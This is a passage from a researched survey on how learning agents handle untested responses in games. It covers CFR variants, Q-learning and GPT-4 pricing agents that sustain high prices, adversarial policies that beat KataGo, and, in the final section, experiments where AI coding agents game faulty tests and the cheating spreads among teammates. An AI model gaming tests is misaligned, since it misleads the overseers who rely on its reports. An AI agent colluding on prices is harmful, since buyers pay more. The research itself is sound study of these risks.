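Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, describe more exactly what CFR achieves. Kreps and Wilson require a player to act optimally at every point where it might have to move. Morrill and colleagues drop this requirement at positions that the other players' strategies rule out, and call the result observable sequential rationality. A player can meet this standard while planning a move that is bad whatever happens, as long as the others never give it the chance.

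The standard still covers positions that a player avoids only through its own choices. In an example by Revan MacQueen, player 1 can take 1 and end the game, or continue. If it continues, player 2 plays Left or Right with equal probability, and player 1 sees the move and then picks either −2 or 2. If player 1 plans to take the 1 but would pick −2 after either move, correcting only one of those later choices makes continuing worth (2 − 2)/2 = 0, still less than 1. A search for improvements along one path at a time therefore finds none. A check at each later position finds both mistakes, and correcting both makes continuing worth 2.

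Morrill and colleagues prove that CFR's play approaches observable sequential rationality, including in games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum. They consider the requirement that this concept leaves out irrelevant when judging play in hindsight, because it concerns situations the player never experienced.

Morrill (2022) argues in *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* that an agent has no reward-based reason to use time and computing power working out how it would act in a state the others never lead it to. If the others notice a weakness, they can steer play towards it, and the agent can then learn to do better in later rounds. This is a good argument when there will be later rounds and the agent can withstand the first loss, which this later learning does not prevent.

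### Forcing every player to make mistakes

A Nash equilibrium strategy can be poor even against a weak opponent. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, note that when an opponent's mistake gives the player an advantage, the strategy may lose all of that advantage. Their remedy uses Selten's trembling hand, which perturbs the game so that players must choose every action *a* at every decision point *I* with at least some small probability *p*(*I*, *a*). A bad plan for any subgame then always lowers the player's expected payoff. As these minimum probabilities shrink to zero, any limit of the perturbed games' equilibria is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the original game.

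In the entry game, suppose every action must be played with probability at least *ξ*. The entrant goes In at least that often, so the incumbent does best to fight with only the minimum probability *ξ*. Going In is worth 1 − 2*ξ* to the entrant. For small *ξ* this is more than the 0 it gets from staying Out, so it goes In as often as it can. As *ξ* shrinks to zero, the only equilibrium that remains is (In, Accommodate).

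Farina and colleagues build this into a fast variant of CFR called CFR+. At a decision with *n* actions, each action has probability

*ξ* + (1 − *nξ*) · (the share that its regret would give it).

This also corrects player 2's plan in the Stop and Go game. With *ξ* = 0.01, player 1 plays Go 1% of the time, so each round adds about 0.019 to player 2's total regret for Right. Under the ordinary CFR rule for summing regrets, that total starts at about −0.49 and becomes positive after about 26 rounds, when player 2 starts to move towards Right. With *ξ* = 0.001, this takes about 250 rounds. Smaller forced mistakes distort the game less but make learning slower.

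Farina and colleagues found the same trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, with decks of six and ten cards. For each method, they recorded the largest regret at any decision point, assuming that play had reached it. In the ten-card game, this regret was about a hundred times larger for ordinary CFR+ than for the version with forced mistakes. Minimum probabilities of 0.005 to 0.01 worked best. At 0.001, rarely reached decisions improved slowly, and at 0.05 or more, the forced mistakes themselves caused high regret.

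They suggested starting with large mistakes and shrinking them, but warned that shrinking them too quickly could lose the benefit. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, adjust the size of the mistakes during the run based on how close the strategies are to equilibrium. Their method converges in two-player zero-sum games, and its final strategies can be used without averaging over all rounds. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) also avoids averaging. In poker-like games, its method's average regret over all decision points was orders of magnitude lower than that of CFR and several other methods.

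All these algorithms are given the rules of the game and make their mistakes in simulation. A learner in a real market would lose money on each mistake, and would also need its opponents to make mistakes.

### Visiting every state many times

A learner that doesn't know the rules can sometimes reach subgame perfection if the game has few distinct situations. In a Markov game, the rewards and the next state depend only on the current state and the players' current moves. Many histories lead to the same state, and the rest of the game is the same after all of them, so a learner can apply what it finds out after one history to the others.

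If a learner estimates the rewards and transitions accurately in every state, it can find a nearly subgame-perfect equilibrium by working backward from the last round. With 20 states and two players who have three actions each, there are 20 × 9 = 180 combinations of a state and a pair of actions. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, estimating each average reward with a standard error of 0.05 takes 400 visits per combination, or 72,000 in total. With ten players, each state has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of actions, and the total rises to about 470 million visits.

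This growth is known as the curse of multiple agents. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) gives general conditions under which a learner can avoid it. The paper studies a central program that controls all the players in an unknown game and searches for an equilibrium. Central control can make hard-to-reach states much easier to reach. Suppose two players must get through a chain of 20 states, and at each state three of the four possible pairs of moves end the episode. Random play gets through about once in 10¹² episodes, while a program that records which pairs failed gets through after at most 60 failures. But if chance alone determines when a state occurs, no program can reach it sooner.

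Learning an equilibrium is also harder than learning to maximise one agent's reward. When the players try a set of strategies, they observe the rewards it brings, but not how much each of them could gain by switching to another strategy. Foster and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is statistically equivalent to a single-agent problem in which the agent never sees the reward it is trying to maximise. Their upper and lower bounds on the amount of data needed are further apart than the best bounds for one agent, and they prove that no reasonable measure of complexity can close the gap. Morrill and colleagues also note that, outside two-player zero-sum games, Nash equilibria are hard to compute even when the game is known.

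Foster and colleagues measure success by how much the players could gain by deviating from the start of the game. Subgame perfection also requires good estimates in states that the equilibrium rarely reaches.

### Reinforcement learners that start near an equilibrium

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that independent reinforcement learners can settle on subgame-perfect play in repeated games. It examines whether pricing programs could keep prices high by punishing each other for undercutting, without any agreement between their owners.

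Their main theorem is about Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. When it receives a reward *r* and moves to state *s*′, it changes the estimate by

*γ* · [*r* + *δ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *γ* is a step size that shrinks over time, *δ* is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. The state is the record of the last few rounds, and in the basic version of the theorem every agent sees every move.

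The agents must start with tables close to those of a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which any deviation causes a definite loss. If the step sizes are small enough, then with probability as close to 1 as we like, the agents' tables always favour the equilibrium actions after every recent history. If the agents are patient enough, such equilibria exist for nearly every feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure alone.

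This differs from learning a subgame-perfect equilibrium from scratch. Because the equilibrium is strict, the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin, so tables close enough to the equilibrium's tables already rank the right actions first. The theorem therefore shows that learning does not destroy the equilibrium, but not how often agents with arbitrary starting tables would find one. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave the size of the region of successful starting points to future work.

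Short memories and exploration help, because they make every state recur. With two players, two actions and a memory of three rounds, there are only 4³ = 64 full-length recent histories, but some are still very rare. If each player chooses at random in 10% of rounds, it departs from its plan with probability 0.05 per round. The probability that both players depart from their plans three rounds in a row is then 0.05⁶, or one in 64 million. Agents that start with wrong estimates for such a state may take a very long time to correct them.

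The second theorem covers a family of methods that includes gradient learning, where each agent gradually changes its strategy in the direction that raises its estimated reward. These agents must also start close to a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium, but the theorem guarantees only that their strategies approach a set of strategies that match the equilibrium at histories with positive probability. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues explain that strategies that differ only at histories with probability zero bring the same rewards, so learning does not move the agents back towards the equilibrium at those histories.

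### Building a model by simulation

Sometimes a program has no description of the rules but can run a simulator. Policy space response oracles (PSRO) is a method for this case. It keeps a small model of the game, containing only a few strategies, and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the current model for an equilibrium.
2. Use reinforcement learning in the simulator to train a strategy for each player that does well against that equilibrium.
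3. Add the new strategies to the model, and estimate their payoffs by running more simulations.

Most versions of PSRO store the model as a table of strategies and payoffs, which is not enough for subgame perfection. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) describes tree-exploiting PSRO, which stores the model as a simplified game tree. In the version by Konicki and colleagues, each branch of the tree represents a whole neural-network policy. The program can therefore solve the model for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, using the algorithm for games with hidden moves.

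Adding every new policy at every decision point would make the tree grow too fast, so the program selects a fixed number of points. It favours those with the largest value of

(probability of reaching the point) × (gain from the new policy there).

A point that the current equilibrium never reaches scores zero, no matter how bad the plan is at that point. The program may still choose such a point because selection is partly random, but it mostly chooses points that the equilibrium already reaches.

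Konicki and colleagues tested the method on a five-round bargaining game in which each player has a private fallback offer, and on a simplified version of the card game Goofspiel. Solving the models with an ordinary Nash solver usually didn't produce subgame-perfect results. In the bargaining game, the worst regret in any subgame was roughly a thousand times larger with that solver than with their own algorithm.

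Training against subgame-perfect equilibria also helped the program find better strategies for the real game. In the bargaining game, regret fell faster than with training against ordinary Nash equilibria, and the difference was statistically significant when the program extended the tree at four or eight points per round. Results for other numbers of points were less consistent. Konicki and colleagues suggest that equilibria based on empty threats may be especially easy to exploit in the real game, which would make them poor targets for training.

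The program's strategies are approximately subgame perfect in the model. For the real game, Konicki and colleagues measured only how much players could gain by deviating from the start. This does not test the players' plans for subgames that play does not reach.

### Predicting histories that nobody has seen

A learner can also use what it has observed to predict what would happen in situations it has not observed. Suppose an incumbent knows that the cost of a price war is proportional to the size of the market. If a fight in a market of size 2 costs 1, it can infer that a fight in a market of size 10 would cost 5, without having fought there.

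This inference is warranted because the incumbent's knowledge leaves only one possibility for the larger market. Foster and colleagues make a similar assumption, called realisability, that the learner's set of possible models includes the true one. To predict what happens in unvisited subgames, the learner also needs a set narrow enough that models which agree on everything it has seen also agree, at least approximately, about those subgames. If the incumbent's set includes a model in which price wars become profitable in markets larger than 5, its experience in small markets cannot rule that model out. Its prediction for a market of size 10 is then a guess that depends on its prior.

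Neural networks make such predictions for any position we give them. AlphaZero's network evaluates positions it has never seen, and its playing strength shows that many of these evaluations are useful. Tests on new positions can support the network's predictions, but mainly for positions similar to the ones tested. The training data can also mislead. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* warns that an opponent can play badly on purpose so that an agent learns a poor strategy, and then change its play to exploit it. An agent that generalises from such games would apply the wrong lesson to positions it has not yet met.

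Similarity between agents can help in the same way. An agent that knows its opponent is an exact copy can predict the copy's reply to any history, even one that neither has visited, by running its own policy on the copy's observations. If the policy is random, this gives the correct probability of each reply. But it doesn't tell the agent what rewards would follow.

If the agent knows only that the opponent has behaved like it so far, it can only guess that the opponent would do the same in a new situation, because two policies can agree on every history that play has reached and differ on all the others. The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues start with a prior that favours similarity, but that prior is not evidence of how the opponent would respond.

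The table compares these methods by what they need and what they guarantee.

| Method | Knowledge or access needed | Premise dropped | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | The whole game | Information comes only from reaching the subgame | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |
| Search from the current position, as in AlphaZero | A model that can restart from any position | Information comes only from reaching the subgame | None, though play is very strong in practice |
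| CFR | The whole game | Information comes only from reaching the subgame | Approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games; no constraint where opponents never go |
| CFR with forced mistakes | The whole game, and mistakes by every player | Also that play does not reach the subgame | In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium of the perturbed game, which approaches subgame perfection as the mistakes shrink |
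| Learning a Markov game with few states | Many visits to every state, usually through control of all players | Play does not reach the subgame often enough | Nearly subgame perfect if the estimates are accurate in every state and the equilibrium can be computed |
| Q-learning with short memory | Starting estimates close to a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium | Play does not reach the subgame, if exploration continues | Agents keep to the equilibrium with high probability |
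| Tree-exploiting PSRO | A simulator that can run any strategies | Play does not reach the subgame | Approximately subgame perfect in the model only |
| Generalisation | A narrow set of models that contains the truth | Observations elsewhere do not settle what happens in the subgame | Only as reliable as the assumed set of models |

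## Threats and cooperation that rest on untested responses

Agents in a real market usually have no rulebook, no simulator and no control over the other players. When a threat deters them, they get no evidence from play about whether it would be carried out.

### Three mistakes about responses

An agent may avoid an action because it fears a punishment that would never come. An entrant that stays out of the market because it wrongly expects a fight gives up a profit, and buyers get no second seller. Entering once would correct this belief.

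The agent may instead be willing to carry out a punishment that harms everyone, including itself. An incumbent may plan to respond to entry with a price war that would hurt both firms, and training has never corrected the plan because no firm has entered. If a firm enters by accident, both firms lose money before the incumbent can learn that the price war hurts it.

A false belief can also sustain cooperation, as with the player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who wrongly expected to be punished for defecting. If that player defects once by mistake, it learns that the other player keeps cooperating. It can then defect in every round, leaving the other with nothing.

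More exploration would therefore correct the entrant's belief, but it would also end the cooperation. Outside a simulator, exploration could reveal the incumbent's plan only by starting the price war.

### Pricing programs that appear to punish

Economists have studied untested responses most closely in simulated markets, where they can freeze a program and look up what it would do in any situation. In the best-known experiment, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two Q-learning programs sell similar products in competition with each other. Each product costs 1 to make. Both sellers charge about 1.47 in the equilibrium of a single round, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

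Each program chooses among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and stores both prices from the previous round. It can therefore be in 15 × 15 = 225 states, and its table holds 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates of future profit. It starts with no information about demand or its rival.

In round *t*, each program picks a random price with probability e^(−*βt*). In the main experiment, *β* is 0.000004, so this probability falls to 1% after about 1.15 million rounds. By then, random choices alone have updated each estimate about 20 times on average. A session ends when each program's preferred price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

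Over 1,000 sessions, the programs gained on average 85% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish, gained little. So did programs that heavily discounted future profit, for which later punishment hardly matters. With a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was 16%, about 12 points of which could come from rounding to the available prices.

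Calvano and colleagues then tested how the programs responded to a deviation. They froze both strategies, forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round, and then let it return to its own strategy. The rival cut its price in the next round, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the undercut. Undercutting lowered the deviating program's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3 to 4%.

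After a small undercut, both programs then charged even less than the undercut price. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would produce this further cut, but a simple drift back to the resting point would not.

They also checked whether each program was best responding to its rival's frozen strategy. In the states that play reached, both programs did so in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect choices was 0.2%. Across all 225 states the average loss was 1.8%, and the programs very rarely played a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Early exploration had taken them to every part of the table, so their behaviour off the path was far from random. But many of those visits came while the rival was still experimenting, so some estimates reflect responses that the rival no longer gives.

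### Whether undercutting would pay

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. If the programs have merely failed to discover that undercutting is profitable, the collusion is "spurious". Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) show in *Algorithmic collusion* that the way programs explore can decide which kind appears. They gave some memoryless programs very optimistic initial estimates, so each disappointing result led them to try another price. These programs settled on high prices, although they could not punish anyone. Memoryless programs that explored at random almost always settled on the lowest price above cost.

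A price drop followed by a recovery does not prove collusion either. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) studied a two-price version of the market and showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern.

A forced undercut can be misleading. Suppose two sellers, A and B, each earn 3 per round when both charge a high price and 2.5 when both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. A always charges the high price. B does too, except that it charges the low price for one round after A undercuts it.

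A would earn more by charging the low price in every round than by keeping the high price. It would earn 4 and 2.5 in turn, an average of 3.25 per round instead of 3. Forcing A to undercut only once makes B's punishment seem to work, because A earns 4, then 0, and then 3 per round again. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is a loss of 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7. But A loses only because it goes back to the high price just as B retaliates.

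Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, looked for such plans in the market with 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, froze them, and computed the most profitable strategy against each program's rival. A one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as in the 2020 experiment, but the most profitable strategy raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already best responding in only one pair.

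This seems to contradict the 2020 finding that about half of the sessions reached an equilibrium on the path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation changed one move at a time and kept the program's own strategy afterwards. Their calculation also replaces the program's strategy in the states that follow a deviation, where it may be poor because the program has had little training in them. They also trained the programs differently, for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best strategy still raised profit by 10.4%.

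Some of their other tests are weaker evidence about deterrence. When they forced a program to raise its price, its rival cut its own, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. But this could still be punishment, since a strategy can punish any departure from the agreed prices, including an increase. When they paired programs from different training runs, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. And when programs faced a scripted rival that would cooperate until undercut and then compete forever, 77% of them undercut it within four rounds. These last two results show that the programs' coordination does not carry over to new partners, but a threat could still work between two programs that trained together.

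The profitable deviations are stronger evidence, because they show that the rival does respond, but too weakly to deter the most profitable deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the outcome as a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the high prices last because neither program tries the deviations that would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical paper, likewise describes how Q-learning firms can become locked into high prices, and classes this as spurious collusion. Lambin attributes the high prices to the programs learning at the same time, and also considers their apparent punishments spurious.

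However, a simple failure to explore does not easily explain why programs that explored at random charged high prices only when they had memory and gave weight to future payoffs. The responses they learned seem to discourage simple undercutting without making the high prices an equilibrium.

A single observation would probably not end this kind of cooperation, because each new result in these experiments moves an estimate only 15% of the way towards the latest evidence, and a profitable plan may require several unfamiliar moves in a row. Ending the cooperation would benefit buyers, who pay higher prices when sellers cooperate.

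Sometimes play does test the punishments. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, studies a market in which a low price may come from a rival's deviation or from weak demand. The programs learned to start temporary price wars in both cases. Because weak demand recurs, price wars are part of normal play and the programs get regular evidence about them. The drawback is that they punish each other when neither has deviated.

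It is also unclear how common such behaviour would be outside Q-learning. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) cites work in which more advanced algorithms did not collude and still earned more than Q-learning did.

### Pricing agents built on language models

A Q-learning program forms its estimates in the market, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text before it sets its first price, so it may predict a price war without having encountered one. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran pairs of GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds in the market from the 2020 experiment. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

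The agents soon charged more than the competitive price. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed profit than when they pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for the newer model GPT-5.2.

In each round, the agents wrote plans for the next one. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences about price wars in these plans, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. To test whether concern about price wars affected prices, they restarted the runs from an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence such as a warning that steep price cuts could set off a price war. The agents then charged substantially more.

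This is good evidence that worry about price wars raises prices when it appears in an agent's plans. It does not show that the worry explains most of the effect, since the plans contained 88,419 sentences in all. It also does not show that the worry was justified. The agents did tend to lower their prices after a competitor's cut, but those data cover only the cuts that agents made, and two agents that both avoid steep cuts never find out what would follow one.

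The way a company sets up its agent can determine whether high prices last. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, where products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full price history, including the competitor's prices, and set a single price each round could keep prices high. Other agents saw summaries of their own past profits and, every 25 rounds, chose the probability of charging each possible price. When two of these agents competed, they responded to failed attempts at high prices by trying lower ones, and prices moved towards the competitive level.

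Mixed pairs could behave differently again, with one agent repeatedly returning to a high price while the other learned to charge a little less and take the customers. This kept both prices above cost. The difference matters because real firms use different models, instructions and information, while most studies match identical or nearly identical agents, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out.

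### Choosing a learning algorithm as a strategy

Designers can choose an agent's response to deviations in advance instead of leaving it to chance. In the 2020 working draft *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché treat the choice of learning algorithm as the strategy. Each principal (the person or company an agent acts for) submits an algorithm and receives its long-run average reward. The algorithms form a learning equilibrium if no principal could do better by submitting a different one. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this equilibrium concept in 2003.

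Clifton and Riché's algorithm divides time into blocks. It starts by learning and following a policy that maximises a measure of total welfare, such as the sum of both agents' rewards. If the other agent departs from this policy during a block, the algorithm spends the next block learning and following a policy that keeps that agent's reward low, and then goes back to cooperating.

Clifton and Riché prove that two copies of this algorithm form a learning equilibrium and reach a policy that at least locally maximizes total welfare. The proof assumes that each agent can check whether the other is cooperating, that both learn well enough within each block, and that no action has permanent effects on the environment. They call this last assumption unrealistic and perhaps the most important shortcoming of their framework.

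The definition compares payoffs only from the start of the game. Like Nash equilibrium, it does not require a punishment to be worth carrying out after a deviation, and the published algorithm's punishments may not be. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Suppose agents A and B both run the algorithm, and B accidentally defects for one block.

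In the next block, A punishes B by defecting, while B cooperates because it has seen only cooperation from A. But B's algorithm compares A's moves with the cooperative policy, so it counts the punishment as a departure. B therefore punishes A in the following block, when A has already gone back to cooperating. They keep alternating punishments, and if the blocks are equally long, each averages (0 − 3)/2 = −1.5 per round. If A had ignored the accident, both would have returned to −1 per round. A therefore does better not to punish, so the pair of algorithms is not subgame perfect.

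A revised algorithm could accept a deserved punishment without retaliating, so the feud would end after one block. A would also lose nothing by punishing, because one block does not change a long-run average. But this defence works only if short-run losses do not matter, and punishing can greatly reduce the punisher's own rewards. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid picking up coins. An agent gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but loses 2 when a coin of its own colour goes to the other agent. Clifton and Riché's agent lowered the rewards of a rival that did not cooperate, but received very low rewards itself as a result.

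Economists can make a punishment credible even when carrying it out lowers the punisher's own payoff. In the penal codes that Dilip Abreu devised for repeated games, failing to carry out a punishment counts as a new deviation and restarts the punishment. Each player then punishes because refusing would leave it worse off.

Principals can also make a punishment credible by giving up the power to stop it. If they cannot change their algorithms after deployment, an algorithm will punish whether or not doing so benefits them. If they can retrain an agent or switch it off, the other side may doubt that they would let a punishment continue when it harms them too. Principals who can inspect each other's algorithms beforehand can also learn about a punishment without triggering it.

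Agents may still punish by mistake. When Clifton and Riché's agents could not check each other's policies directly, they used a statistical test to judge whether the other was cooperating. An agent that took a different but equally good route to its own coin could fail this test. Clifton and Riché avoided this by keeping the agents' policies fairly random, and report that the experiments needed a fair amount of tuning.

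### Subgame perfection is not safety

Requiring subgame perfection would remove the incumbent's harmful price war and the entrant's fear of a fight that would not happen, but it can also make everyone worse off.

Suppose two agents play one round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one defects. Afterwards, each agent can destroy 5 points of its own payoff and 5 of the other's. Doing so would lower its own payoff, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium neither agent destroys points, both defect, and each gets 1. But if both could commit to destroying points whenever the other defects, an agent that defected alone would get 4 − 5 = −1. Both would then cooperate and get 3. Subgame perfection rules out this threat even though both agents would gain from it.

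The threat is dangerous if agents make mistakes. Let each agent defect by accident with probability *p*. If only one slips, it ends up with −1 and the other with −5. If both slip, each gets 1 − 10 = −9. Each agent's expected payoff is therefore

3(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)(−1 − 5) − 9*p*² = 3 − 12*p*.

The commitment is better than mutual defection only if *p* is below 1/6. A threat to destroy 2 points would still deter deliberate defection, because 4 − 2 is less than 3. The same calculation then gives 3 − 6*p*, so the commitment is better than mutual defection whenever *p* is below 1/3. Clifton and Riché similarly want punishments to be only as severe as deterrence requires.

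Subgame perfection sets no such limit on how severe a threat can be, and it does not account for harm to anyone who is not a player. In the market from the 2020 experiment, firms can sustain monopoly prices by threatening to return to competitive prices forever after any undercut. The best undercut would earn a firm about 0.41 instead of 0.34 for one round, but only 0.22 per round afterwards. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable for any discount factor above about 0.4. The threat is credible because competing forever is an equilibrium. The resulting cartel is subgame perfect, and its customers pay the monopoly price in every round.

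Accidents can also end cooperation that relies on permanent punishment. If each of two firms undercuts by accident in 1% of rounds, their cartel lasts about 50 rounds on average, and then they compete forever. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents that always defect are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium from the start, no matter how much they would gain by cooperating.

Calvano and colleagues never saw their programs learn permanent punishment. They explain that a program's random experiments would soon have triggered the punishment and trapped both programs at low profits. The programs instead learned to return to high prices after a few rounds, which helped sellers recover from accidental punishment and kept prices high for buyers.

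## Testing and deploying agents whose unvisited behaviour is unknown

Developers usually test whether a group of agents is safe by running it many times and watching for trouble. If nothing goes wrong in 10,000 independent episodes, they can be 95% confident that trouble arises in fewer than about 3 episodes in 10,000, because a more common problem would probably have appeared. A system that runs a million episodes a day could still go wrong up to about 300 times a day. The estimate also holds only under the conditions of the test, which doesn't show what the agents would do in situations that no episode reached.

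The limit also stops applying when conditions change. In the entry game, a group in which entrants always stay Out passes any number of tests, even if the incumbent plans a harmful price war. But an entrant may later go In because it is new and has never learned to fear a fight, because a software fault sends it In by accident, or because the government starts paying entrants a subsidy of 2, which makes In better than Out whatever the incumbent does. Each of these turns an off-path history into an actual one, and the developer learns of the incumbent's plan only when the price war starts.

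*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. In one experiment, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to follow the American rule of moving right for emergency vehicles and another to follow an Indian rule of moving left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in only 2. Each convention works among drivers who share it, so testing each model only with copies of itself would not have revealed the problem. Models newer than GPT-3.5 might agree on a side if they had time to talk, but drivers often have to react before they can communicate.

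Agents can also reach untested situations just by reacting to each other, even without a newcomer or fault. Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon adjusted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go provides more detailed evidence. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to find positions that KataGo handled badly.

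Researchers froze KataGo and had the adversary play against it repeatedly, training the adversary only on its own moves. While planning, the adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see or change the network's weights. During the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against this version.

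Training a new adversary against the patched program produced a different attack, in which the adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The attack also works on the unpatched program. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo used no search, and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is more than enough to beat the best humans. At 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

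The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the ring, often estimating its own chance of winning at 99% until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Why self-play missed the ring

In self-play, a position enters the training data only if one of the two copies steers the game towards it. If both copies wrongly evaluate rings as safe, neither has a reason to attack one or to avoid building one, so training doesn't correct the error. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to remove easily discovered weaknesses, so the remaining ones are those a similar opponent rarely exploits.

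This resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, except that KataGo, like AlphaZero, is given the rules and can search ahead. It still relies on its network to evaluate positions unlike those it trained on. Its play is also further from equilibrium than the incumbent's plan to fight, because in a two-player zero-sum game no opponent could beat an equilibrium strategy as consistently as the adversary beats KataGo.

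In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the vulnerability.

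All three defended programs lost to newly trained attackers:

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games started from attack positions (network of December 2023) | Uses a new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Games started from attack positions (network of May 2024) | Builds a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Continues from the earlier rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
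| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | Adapts the original ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help against attacks that the programs had trained on. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used 32 search steps per move. But after the adversary trained further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 steps. In the nine-round experiment, the separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's computing budget, though its win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched 4,096 steps. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against.

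Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because the vision transformer had the same weakness. They suggest, but have not shown directly, that playing only against an opponent with identical reasoning discourages exploration. They mention training against a varied population of opponents as a possible remedy. The newest network in their tests dates from May 2024, so the results do not show whether the Go programs of 2025 and 2026 still have the weakness.

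### One accepted cheat

A single unfamiliar event can also change how an agent behaves from then on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents worked on programming problems. One test for each problem expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by having its program return the wrong answer.

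When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents whose record included an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Testing the model alone would have shown only the 7% rate, because an agent working alone never sees a teammate's accepted cheat.

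Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

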